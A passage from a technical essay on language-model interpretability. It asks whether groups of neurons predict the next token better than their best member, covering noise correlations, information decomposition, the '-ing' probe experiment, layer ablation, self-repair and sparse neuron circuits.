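$$d'^2=\frac{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2-2\rho\,\delta_1\delta_2}{1-\rho^2},\qquad w_1\propto\delta_1-\rho\,\delta_2,\quad w_2\propto\delta_2-\rho\,\delta_1$$

In the example *δ₂* is 0, so the gain depends entirely on *ρ*. Accuracy is 87% when the correlation is 0.9 but only 72% when it is 0.5. A neuron that is useless on its own therefore has to share most of the other neuron's noise to improve accuracy much.

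The formula also shows when correlated noise between two informative neurons improves accuracy. If both have a separation of 1 and independent noise, the pair reaches 76% accuracy. With a noise correlation of 0.3, accuracy falls to 73% if both are more active on positives. It rises to 80% if one is more active on positives and the other on negatives, because subtracting one neuron's activity from the other's adds their signals and removes shared noise. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke describe this as the sign rule, which says that noise correlations help when they have the opposite sign to the correlation between the neurons' average responses.

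*High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* (Azeredo da Silveira and Berry, 2014) shows that, in theory, positive correlations can reduce the error rate by many orders of magnitude in groups of a few tens of neurons. The benefit seems smaller in real brains. *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* (2022) summarises recordings from living animals, in which researchers have most often found correlations that limit information, and only relatively rarely ones that increase it.

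Cancelling neurons are easy to miss in a language model. Gurnee and colleagues began both their new selection methods by keeping only the neurons with the largest differences between class means. Neuron 2 has no such difference, so this filter would discard it before any probe could use it.

### A code that only the combination carries

In the most extreme case, neither neuron in a pair is informative alone, and no linear probe can fully use the two together. Suppose each neuron is either on or off, all four combinations are equally common, and the context is positive only if exactly one neuron is on (the exclusive-or rule). Each neuron is then on in half of the positive contexts and half of the negative ones, so a prediction from either neuron alone is right 50% of the time.

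A linear probe with weights *w₁* and *w₂* and offset *b* would have to satisfy four conditions:

$$w_1+b>0,\quad w_2+b>0,\quad b<0,\quad w_1+w_2+b<0$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$, and adding the last two gives $w_1+w_2+2b<0$. These contradict each other, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. Logistic regression does even worse, because its loss is lowest when both weights are zero, and it then assigns every context a probability of one half. Adding the product of the two activations as a third input lets the probe get all four combinations right, because $a_1+a_2-2a_1a_2$ is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives.

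Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke describe a more general version in which two brain cells have the same average responses to two stimuli, but their noise correlation depends on the stimulus. Only someone who sees both cells can tell which stimulus was present.

Such a code would also be hard for the model's last step to use. If the normalisation stays fixed, logits are linear in the neurons' activations, so two neurons can't directly raise a token's logit when either is on alone without also raising it when both are on. The token could still be the most probable only when exactly one neuron is on, if other tokens overtook it when both or neither were on. A later MLP layer could also compute the exclusive-or.

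### Telling the causes apart

Before looking for a cause, a researcher has to establish that the gain is real. Extra neurons never worsen a probe's best fit to its training data, so only the gain on held-out text is informative. Even that gain may be too small to be convincing. If only the group probe is right in 60 of 1,000 test contexts and only the single-neuron probe is right in 40, the gain is two percentage points with a standard error of about one, which is weak evidence of an advantage. A useful control adds the same number of neurons to the best one, but with their activations randomly shuffled across all the contexts. The real group should gain more than this control.

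The next step is to see how accuracy changes with *k*. Under coverage it rises in steps until the group covers every kind of positive. In disambiguation or cancellation it may jump when the right partner joins. With averaging it rises quickly and then flattens, but accuracy would flatten near 100% even with independent noise. Rewriting the averaging formula removes this ambiguity:

$$\frac{1}{d'^2}=\frac{\rho}{\delta^2}+\frac{1-\rho}{\delta^2}\cdot\frac{1}{k}$$

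Plotting $1/d'^2$ against $1/k$ gives a straight line. If it meets the vertical axis above zero, the group has a ceiling.

*Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (Kafashan, Jaffe et al., 2021) uses a plot of this kind for about 330 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice watching moving stripes. The points lie almost exactly on a line with an intercept above zero. The paper extrapolates from the same model and estimates that tens of thousands of neurons would carry 95% of the available information about the direction of movement.

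The order in which neurons are added to the group also affects the curve. When Kafashan and colleagues added the most useful neurons first, about 30% of the neurons carried 90% of the recorded information about one pair of directions, but only about 55% of the information about a neighbouring pair. Adding the best neurons first can therefore make a curve flatten early even if the noise is independent, so the researchers averaged over many random orders. Studies of language models usually choose the best neurons first, so a flattening curve in those studies isn't enough to show redundancy.

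Shuffling is a more direct test. For each neuron separately, the researcher randomly reassigns its activations among contexts in the same class. This preserves each neuron's distribution within each class but removes the correlations between neurons there. In the mouse data, information grew in proportion to the number of neurons after shuffling, so the original correlations had been limiting it. The table shows the results of fitting a new linear probe to the invented groups after shuffling.

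| Cause | Best neuron | Group | Group after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, 16 neurons, ρ = 0 | 69% | 98% | 98% |
| Averaging, 16 neurons, ρ = 0.3 | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Coverage, 4 neurons | 62.5% | 100% | 84% |
| Disambiguation, 2 neurons | 75% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Cancellation, 2 neurons | 69% | 100% | 69% |
| Exclusive-or, 2 neurons | 50% | at most 75% | 50% |

Shuffling improves predictions from a group whose neurons share noise and worsens predictions from a group that depends on particular combinations of activations. In a real group, several causes can partly offset each other, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the noise is independent.

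The signs of the weights can reveal cancellation. When a probe only averages, each neuron's weight has the same sign as the difference between its class means. Suppose *δ₁* is 1, *δ₂* is 0.2 and *ρ* is 0.5. Neuron 2 is slightly more active on positives, but its best weight is negative, because it is more useful for removing noise than for detecting "-ing". A probe's weights therefore don't show what each neuron responds to. They are also hard to estimate when they depend on correlations. A group of 90 neurons has 4,005 pairwise correlations, and *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* warns that its ten repetitions per stimulus would probably be too few to fit them well. This problem is less serious for language models, because text is much easier to collect than recordings of mice.

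To find an exclusive-or code, a researcher needs a nonlinear probe, such as a small decision tree or a logistic regression that includes products of activations. She should also fit a nonlinear probe to each neuron alone, because a linear probe can miss a pattern in a single neuron's activations.

### Redundant and synergistic information

Information theory offers a way to describe joint codes without choosing a probe. In a balanced two-class task, the mutual information *I*(*A*;*Y*) between neuron A's activation and the label *Y* is at most 1 bit. Partial information decomposition divides the information in two neurons into a redundant part *R* that either neuron provides, unique parts *U* that only one provides, and a synergistic part *S* that requires both:

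$$I(A;Y)=R+U_A,\qquad I(B;Y)=R+U_B$$
$$I(A,B;Y)=R+U_A+U_B+S$$

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, use two letters to explain the difference between redundant and synergistic information. If both letters contain the same message, the information is redundant. If one contains an encrypted message and the other contains the key, the information is synergistic. The exclusive-or code is like the encrypted message and its key, because all of its information (1 bit) is synergistic.

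These are three equations with four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third gives *S* − *R*, so the data determine the difference between synergy and redundancy but not the amount of either. In the disambiguation example, each neuron provides 0.31 bits and the pair provides 1 bit, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.38 bits.

Separating them requires a further definition, and researchers don't agree on one. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals and show that some of the properties people want from such a measure are incompatible. The original measure, from 2010, counts 1 bit as redundant when the target is a pair of independent bits and each source is one of those bits, even though the sources share no information.

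A popular rule sets redundancy equal to the information in the less informative source. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that this suits normally distributed variables but may give only an upper limit on redundancy for others. If two coverage neurons each fire on a different half of the positives, each provides 0.31 bits, and the rule counts all of that information as redundant even though the neurons never fire together.

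Larger groups add further difficulties. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) gives the number of separate terms as 4 for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four. Riedl and Rosas consider the full calculation intractable from six sources upwards. A common shortcut is to subtract the sum of the single neurons' information from that of the whole group:

$$I(X_1,\ldots,X_k;Y)-\sum_i I(X_i;Y)$$

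A positive score means that synergy outweighs redundancy, so a group with a negative score can still have synergy. For example, if each neuron in the disambiguation pair has an exact duplicate, the group still provides 1 bit, but the sum of what the neurons provide individually doubles to 1.25 bits. The score falls from +0.38 to −0.25, although the group still combines information in the same way.

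A group can beat its best member without a positive score. When neurons have independent noise within each class, the score can't be above zero, yet 16 such neurons raised the accuracy from 69% to 98%. Riedl and Rosas propose synergy as the criterion for claims that a whole is more than the sum of its parts. But a positive score alone doesn't support the radical claim that individual neurons stand for nothing, because the four coverage neurons score +0.45 even though each has a plain meaning.

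*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) estimated synergy and redundancy in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The researchers recorded the size of each attention head's output, or each expert's in a mixture-of-experts model, while the model wrote 100-token answers. They then calculated how much information the activity of each pair of heads or experts carried about that pair's later activity. Synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. Redundant late layers would fit an ensemble of similar votes, but this is only indirect evidence about prediction neurons, because the study didn't measure individual neurons and analysed information about later activity rather than about the next token.

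## The "-ing" experiment on single neurons and groups

The "-ing" experiment by Lad and colleagues is the most direct test of whether a group of neurons predicts the next token better than its best member. They were led to it by the finding that a language model still works surprisingly well after losing a whole layer.

### Deleting and swapping layers

They ran each model on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They either deleted one layer, so that the residual stream skipped both its attention and its MLP, or swapped the order of two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, which is how often the top-ranked token is correct.

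That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruins the predictions and spreads the model's probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers does similar damage in the Pythia models, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stay the same. Deleting or swapping middle layers does little damage, and swapping does less than deleting.

Lad and colleagues explain this robustness with an idea from image recognition. In 2016, Veit and colleagues argued that networks with residual connections behave like ensembles, collections of models that vote on an answer. Take a stream $x_0$ and two layers $f_1$ and $f_2$:

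$$x_2=x_0+f_1(x_0)+f_2\big(x_0+f_1(x_0)\big)$$

If $f_2$ were linear, the last term would split into $f_2(x_0)$ and $f_2(f_1(x_0))$. The output would then be the sum of four routes through the network: one that skips both layers, one through only the first, one through only the second, and one through both. With $L$ layers there are $2^L$ routes, and deleting a layer removes half of them. A network without residual connections has only one route, and deleting any layer breaks it.

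The comparison with voting is loose. Real layers aren't linear, so the routes aren't separate networks, and each member of an ordinary ensemble gives a complete answer. Prediction ensembling is also a narrower claim, because it concerns only next-token prediction in the second half of the model.

Layer deletion is weak evidence for that claim. Suppose each layer were needed for a different tenth of all predictions and had no effect on the rest. Deleting any one layer would then leave 90% of the predictions intact, well within the observed range, even though no layer duplicates another's function. Deleting several layers at once would help distinguish specialisation from voting. With specialised layers, each deletion would change about another tenth of the predictions, whereas with voting, the first few deletions should change few predictions and later ones more. Later layers may also compensate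 for a missing one (self-repair).

The size of the deleted part matters too. GPT-2 XL divides 1.5 billion parameters among 48 layers, while a Pythia model of about the same size has 24. Deleting a layer therefore removes less of GPT-2. Lad and colleagues give this as one reason GPT-2 is more robust, along with its training with dropout.

### Four stages and the neurons in them

From these interventions and several other measurements, they propose that a model works in four overlapping stages.

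| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Severe damage from deleting or swapping the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features of the text | Probes find features more easily, but the provisional prediction hardly improves |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into likely next tokens | Prediction neurons appear, and the provisional prediction moves towards the final one |
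| Residual sharpening | Removes features that add noise to the prediction | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

The neuron counts come from the kurtosis and skew of each neuron's logit effect. Prediction neurons, which strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens, appear around the middle of the model and are most common at about 85% of its depth. Their share falls in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where they are outnumbered by suppression neurons, which strongly lower the logits of a small set. In the best-performing models of Phi, Microsoft's family of small models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. These shares are five to eight times those in GPT-2 and three to seven times those in Pythia, so the shares in GPT-2 should be about 2–5%.

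The provisional prediction approaches the final one fastest in the layers where prediction neurons become more common. Phi-1 has fewer of these neurons than the later Phi models, and its provisional predictions converge more slowly. But the MLPs' outputs also grow larger over the same layers, so the faster convergence could have more than one cause. Near the end of the model, convergence continues and sometimes speeds up while prediction neurons become rarer. Lad and colleagues treat this as a sign of a separate final stage and acknowledge that they haven't isolated what makes the models differ.

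One test of the final stage ran each of five consecutive layers twice. Repeating a block of layers in the second half of a model made the output distribution more concentrated than repeating an earlier block did. This is consistent with the final stage sharpening predictions, but the repeated layers also contain attention heads, prediction neurons and other components, so the effect can't be attributed specifically to suppression neurons.

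Another limit of counting neurons by their weights is that the counts don't show what the neurons do on a given text. A layer may contain many prediction neurons of which only a few are active. The problem is easiest to see in models that run the same block of layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* finds prediction and suppression neurons in the repeated block of one such model, Ouro. Their weights are the same on every pass, so the counts are too, even if the neurons do different things on each pass.

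The layer swaps seem at first to be evidence against voting, because layers that all vote for "swimming" might be expected to write in similar directions. In the second half of the model, an MLP moved to a neighbouring position still writes in much the same direction, which is nearly at right angles to its neighbours' outputs. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that these MLPs are highly specialised.

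But small shared contributions can add up. Suppose 20 MLPs each have an output of length 1, with a component of 0.1 in the direction that raises "swimming", and the remaining parts of the outputs are all at right angles to one another. Any two outputs are then nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only 0.01, yet together the 20 MLPs add 2 in the direction of "swimming". Nearly perpendicular outputs are therefore compatible with voting but aren't evidence for it.

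### How the probes worked

The "-ing" experiment looks for an ensemble at the level of neurons. Given a context of 24 tokens, a probe predicts whether the next token ends in "-ing". Half of the examples do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The probes read GPT-2 XL's activations at the token just before the one in question. The next token can't affect those activations, because information in GPT-2 flows only from earlier positions to later ones.

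Lad and colleagues used 32 prediction and suppression neurons, about one in every 10,000 in the model, chosen by their effect on "-ing" tokens. The appendix to the 2024 version ranks neurons by the "mean absolute difference" in their logit effects, apparently between tokens that end in "-ing" and tokens that don't, and shows the top 36. The June 2025 revision adds that positive skew identifies the prediction neurons and negative skew identifies the suppression neurons.

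The revision's main text also calls the chosen neurons "high-variance", which is a different criterion. Partition neurons, such as the one for tokens that begin with a space, have high variance, but they may affect "-ing" tokens no differently from others. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose one criterion.

Choosing neurons by their weights, rather than by how well they fit the labels, keeps accidents in the examples from affecting the choice. It also picks neurons that can directly change the scores of "-ing" tokens, not ones that only detect a cue such as "were". But the 32 chosen neurons may not include the most informative one in GPT-2 XL.

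They then trained a linear probe on each neuron separately and ranked the neurons by probe accuracy. Finally, they trained probes on groups of the top *k* neurons and compared the accuracy of all the probes with the model's own.

### What the single neurons and the groups achieved

The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. Groups did better than single neurons and, at some group sizes, better than the model. The accuracy axis of the published plot is marked from 50% to 85%, so even the best group was far from perfectly accurate.

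Lad and colleagues describe the group result in two slightly different ways in the June 2025 revision. In the main text, they write that "ensemble probes trained on prediction neurons" beat both single neurons and the model. They are more cautious in the plot's caption, where they write that groups "occasionally exceed" the model's accuracy and that the result is "consistent with" prediction ensembling. They also describe the groups there simply as groups of neurons.

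Because of this difference, a ranking by single-neuron accuracy should put the best suppression neurons first. If the groups followed that ranking across both types, even the smallest groups would contain suppression neurons. The groups left out the neurons that predict best individually if they contained only prediction neurons. The plot has only one line for groups, so it doesn't show which neurons they contained.

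Lad and colleagues infer from the result that there is "an important interplay between the two neuron types". To test this, they could compare three groups of the same size: prediction neurons, suppression neurons and a mix of both. An interplay should give the mixed group an advantage over the other two, but a plot with a single line for groups can't show whether that advantage exists.

It may seem odd that neurons which lower the scores of "-ing" tokens are the best at predicting them. But the suppression neuron for years is most active when a year is likely to follow, and the "-ing" neurons may behave in the same way. Suppression neurons also tend to be in late layers, where the stream already contains much of the prediction. Because the stream is a sum of earlier contributions $c_1, c_2, \ldots$, a neuron's input is a sum too:

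$$w_{in}\cdot x=\sum_j w_{in}\cdot c_j$$

If dozens of earlier components each make "-ing" slightly more likely, a late neuron's input can reflect their total, and a probe on that neuron alone can read the result. So the strong single neurons are compatible with prediction ensembling. They still show that much of the information can be read from one neuron, even if many components produced it.

This also means that the neurons in a group may not be independent of one another. If a suppression neuron in layer 45 responds to the output of a prediction neuron in layer 35, their activations partly measure the same thing.

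### The comparison with the model

When a group beats the model, its probe has had an easier task, because it answers a yes-or-no question while the model has to choose among 50,257 tokens. The model's top token can also be misleading about the suffix. In the sentence about the children after lunch, the model might give "home" 20% and "swimming", "hiking", "fishing" and "shopping" 15% each. The top token would not end in "-ing", even though "-ing" tokens would have at least 60% of the total probability. A fairer comparison would add up the model's probabilities for all tokens with the suffix.

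The balanced examples also favour the probe, because it was trained on examples in which half of the tokens end in "-ing", while the model learned from ordinary text, in which far fewer do. Suppose that 2% of tokens in ordinary text end in "-ing", and that a certain context is ten times as common before such tokens as before others. In that context, the correct probability of an "-ing" token is 17% in ordinary text but 91% in the balanced set. The model would therefore predict "no" where the probe predicts "yes", even though each prediction is right for the data it was trained on.

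The choice of cut-off can have a large effect on accuracy. If all the available evidence is one number that follows a bell curve in each class, with the two means two standard deviations apart, the best cut-off for balanced examples gives an accuracy of 84%. A reader with the same evidence who assumes that only 2% of tokens end in "-ing", and answers "yes" only when the probability exceeds one half, uses a stricter cut-off and scores 59% on the same examples.

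The model's accuracy is therefore a weak benchmark for both the groups and the best suppression neurons. A better one would be the accuracy of a probe trained on the same examples, with the model's log odds that the next token ends in "-ing" as its only input. This probe would learn the right cut-off for the balanced set, so a group that still beat it would contain information missing from the model's final probability for the suffix.

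Such information alone wouldn't support prediction ensembling, however. If the model's output combines its neurons' predictions, a few neurons that predict the text better than the output does are evidence that the model uses their information imperfectly. If the label were the model's own top token, the model would be right by definition, and the experiment would measure how much of the model's choice each neuron and each group can recover.

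### From a better group to an ensemble

The groups' advantage over single neurons is more relevant to the hypothesis than their advantage over the model. But it was tested on only one suffix in one model, and taken literally, the "-ing" label covers several kinds of word, including "swimming", "during", "nothing", "spring" and "king". If each neuron predicted one kind, a group would do better than a single neuron. Repeating the test with a narrower label would show whether the advantage remains.

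The test also compares groups with the best of only 32 neurons. GPT-2 XL has about 307,000, so a single neuron elsewhere in the model might match the group. Choosing the best neuron from the whole model, using only training examples, would give a stronger baseline.

Neither the text nor the appendix of Lad and colleagues' paper describes probes on randomly chosen neurons. This control is important because even random groups improve as they grow, as they did in the Pythia experiments. If 32 random neurons from the same layers gained as much over their best member as the "-ing" neurons did, the gain would be little evidence that the "-ing" neurons are a special group.

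They also don't describe a probe on a whole layer, which would show how much of the readable information the group contains. A group at 84% would hold nearly all of it if the layer reached 86%, but would miss much of it if the layer reached 98%. Nor do they report removing the group from the model. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the neurons carry more information about the next token together than singly, but not that the model depends on them jointly.

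Ranking neurons by their individual accuracy adds a bias in the other direction. The top neurons may all make the same mistakes, so neurons chosen for how well they work together could do better than the published groups. But reporting whichever of the many group sizes does best on the test examples makes the groups' advantage look larger than it is.

### What could produce the gain

The "-ing" result makes the exclusive-or code an unlikely cause of a group advantage, because a logistic probe can't use that code. The other four causes are still possible: coverage, disambiguation, cancellation and averaging out noise.

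If 32 neurons were each 60% accurate and had independent noise, a probe on all of them could average out the noise and reach 92%, more than any probe in the plot. Under this simple model, either most of the neurons are less than 60% accurate or their errors overlap.

The neurons could just as plausibly cover different words, since many kinds of word end in "-ing". Scoring each of the 32 neurons separately on verbs, nouns and prepositions would test this. Shuffling their activations within each class would show whether shared noise limits the group or the probe relies on particular combinations.

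The published versions also differ in how firmly they state the wider account. The 2024 abstract proposes "four universal stages of inference" based on eight models. The June 2025 revision covers 16 models, adding the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, and refers to a four-stage framework. The NeurIPS version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents the stages as a hypothesis and renames the last one "residual calibration". It keeps prediction ensembling as the third stage, which it describes as the point where the model aggregates its hidden states into plausible next tokens. That description doesn't require any particular neurons to form a group.

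## Removing, steering and tracing groups of neurons

To find out how much a model depends on a group of neurons, researchers have to change the neurons' activations while the model runs and observe the effect on its output, because probes and logit effects cannot show this dependence.

The most common intervention is ablation, which replaces an activation with a value that carries no information about the current text. The replacement can be zero, the neuron's average over many texts, or its activation on some unrelated text (resample ablation). Zero is simple, but it can be outside the neuron's normal range. If a neuron normally varies between 2 and 3, setting it to zero puts the model in a state that no text produces, which may harm its predictions beyond the effect of losing the neuron's information. The average is usually less disruptive. Resampling preserves the neuron's normal variation,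 but the result depends on which text supplies the replacement, so researchers average over several.

### The joint effect of a group

Let Δ(*S*) be the drop in the right token's logit when a researcher ablates every neuron in the set *S*. Comparing it with the drops from ablating the neurons one at a time gives a measure of how they work together:

$$J(S)=\Delta(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\Delta(\{i\})$$

Suppose two neurons normally add 1.9 and 0.1 to the logit of "swimming", but the second adds 1.9 when the first is ablated. Ablating either neuron alone lowers their total from 2.0 to 1.9, while ablating both lowers it to 0. If "swimming" started with a probability of 50%, either single ablation would leave it at 47.5%, and a researcher who ran only those tests would wrongly conclude that neither neuron matters much. Ablating both would lower the probability to 12%.

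A small drop from removing one neuron can also accurately reflect that neuron's contribution. If 20 neurons each add 0.1 to the logit whatever the others do, removing any one lowers the logit by 0.1, removing all 20 lowers it by 2.0, and *J* is zero. In a relay, where one neuron activates another that adds 2.0 to the logit, removing either or both lowers the logit by 2.0.

| Arrangement | Sum of single drops | Joint drop | *J* |
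|---|---|---|---|
| 20 neurons that vote | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 neurons, one backing up the other | 0.2 | 2.0 | +1.8 |
| 2 neurons in a relay | 4.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

The model depends on the group equally in all three cases, so Δ(*S*) measures how much the group matters and *J* describes how its members combine. A large Δ(*S*) still has to be compared with the drop from ablating the same number of control neurons outside the group.

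In its simplest form, prediction ensembling implies a large Δ(*S*) and a *J* near zero. Testing this on the 32 "-ing" neurons would take 32 single ablations and one joint ablation, plus the same number of each for control neurons. Finding an unknown group this way is much harder because GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, too many to test them all for backups.

### Self-repair

Real models have backups of this kind, at least among parts larger than neurons. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the logit of the model's top token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated, including the consequences in later layers.

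They expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt the layers that depend on it. It was smaller on most prompts and in most layers. To see why, they recalculated every later layer's direct effect after the ablation. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and several later MLPs that had been lowering the token's logit lowered it less. This compensation is known as self-repair. Dropout can't explain it, because the model was trained without dropout.

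Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the phenomenon for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. (Both terms are changes, so a drop is negative.) If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

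Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. Single ablations therefore tend to understate a component's effect, and the average amount of self-repair doesn't predict by how much on a given token.

Some of this compensation involves no backup at all. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP run side by side within a layer, so nothing follows the last layer's heads except the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even there. The normalisation divides by the stream's standard deviation, so if an ablation reduces this from *s* to *s′*, the right token's logit *z* changes by

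$$\Delta z=\Big(\frac{s}{s'}-1\Big)z+\frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 15 above the average logit, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation makes *s* 2% larger than *s′*. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution because it applies to the entire logit.

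Across many layers, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head mattered most. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure only a rough guide. They found the problem most severe with zero ablation, which can change the size of the stream considerably, and they recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping *s* fixed during the test.

Neurons contribute to self-repair through what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Ablating only the neuron raises the logit by 0.7, and ablating both lowers it by 0.3. *J* is therefore 0.3 − (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.7, although neither component is a backup for the other.

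A few neurons in the last MLP layer often did much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, at least one of the layer's 11,008 neurons offset 10% or more of the head's direct effect by itself in over 40% of cases. But which neurons did this depended on the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the repair is linked to suppression neurons. If so, removing a component that promotes "-ing" tokens could make "-ing" suppression neurons less active, which would undo part of the damage.

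Rushing and Nanda also discuss a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer reduces the remaining error in the prediction carried by the stream. A later component can therefore reduce error that an earlier one left in place. When they added a head's output back into its own input, some heads contributed less, as expected if the error had already been reduced, but others contributed more. They also noticed that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired at all.

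In both iterative inference and prediction ensembling, many components contribute to one prediction. If the components act independently, as in an ensemble, the others don't compensate when one is removed and *J* is near zero, whereas components that iteratively correct a shared prediction do compensate, which makes *J* positive. Measuring *J* for groups of prediction neurons would help distinguish the two accounts. The self-repair experiments don't do this, because they ablated heads or whole layers. Ablating a single neuron may trigger less repair, since it usually changes the residual stream much less than a head or layer does.

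### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated and preserved groups of MLP neurons. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, in which a model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They paired each sentence with a version whose subject had the other grammatical number. They used 300 such pairs for each of four sentence patterns to choose the neurons, and tested the choice on 40 other pairs.

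They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for a behaviour. Let *m* be the average logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit *C*, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measured *m*(*C*). For the reverse test, they set the circuit's own neurons to their averages and left the rest, $\bar C$, alone. With *M* for the intact model and ∅ for the model with all the neurons averaged, the two scores are

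$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model's logit for the right verb is 4.0 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and this gap falls to 0.5 when every neuron is set to its average activation. If the gap is 3.8 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.94. If the gap is 0.7 without the circuit, completeness is (0.7 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.06.

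Completeness also measures the effect of a joint ablation. It equals 1 − Δ(*C*)/Δ(all neurons), where Δ is the drop in *m* instead of in a single logit. The activations of neurons outside the circuit can change during this test, so a score near zero also means that those neurons did not compensate for the ablation.

Testing every possible circuit is impossible, so Arora and colleagues scored each neuron and kept the highest-scoring ones. Their method, RelP, multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two versions of a sentence by the rate at which *m* changes with that activation (the gradient). Because a plain gradient can be misleading in a network with many nonlinear steps, RelP computes it in a simplified copy of the model that holds the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and part of the activation function at their values for the current text.

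A gated neuron still multiplies two quantities that both depend on the stream, so multiplying the gradient by the input would count the input's contribution twice. For example, if $y=x^2$ and $x=3$, the gradient is 6, and multiplying it by *x* gives 18, although *y* is 9. RelP halves the gradient at such products, so the scores add up correctly from layer to layer. It needs one backward pass, while the researchers' version of integrated gradients, an older method, needs ten. The researchers use the simplified copy only to select the neurons, and they test faithfulness and completeness on the original model.

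In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, or less than one in 2,000, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two, so the number of distinct neurons may be even smaller. Attention still operated normally, so the result doesn't mean that 200 neurons could produce the right verb on their own.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than the SAE circuits, but with RelP the difference disappeared. Tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters led to similar conclusions. Earlier studies had made neurons look much worse because their baseline was the coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis. Circuits of these coordinates had to be about 100 times as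 large as circuits of neurons.

The circuit is small, but no single neuron dominates it. For sentences like the one about the secretaries, Arora and colleagues listed the top neurons of a larger circuit of 500 units. At the last word before the verb, the highest attribution score was 0.52, followed by 0.36, 0.27, several around 0.25 and dozens of smaller scores. Many neurons active at the subject respond to singular or plural nouns, and those at the last word respond to whether the coming verb is singular or plural. Some don't fit this pattern neatly. The top neuron, for example, has high positive activations on the English word "it" and strongly negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

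When the researchers kept the 1,000 best neurons and removed connections between them, they still needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. The evidence therefore favours a sparse group over both a single neuron and a code spread over the whole layer. It doesn't show whether the neurons contribute independently or depend on one another, because the researchers didn't compare the effect of ablating them together with the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. Choosing neurons by their individual scores could also miss backup neurons that matter only when another neuron is absent.

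### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The answer takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They kept the 257 neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the top five tokens. They picked 23 of these by hand, using automatically written descriptions of what activates each neuron, and sorted them into six clusters.

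| Cluster | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

To check these labels, they steered each cluster by multiplying its neurons' activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six clusters changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name a different state's capital. Steering the "state" cluster didn't change the top answer.

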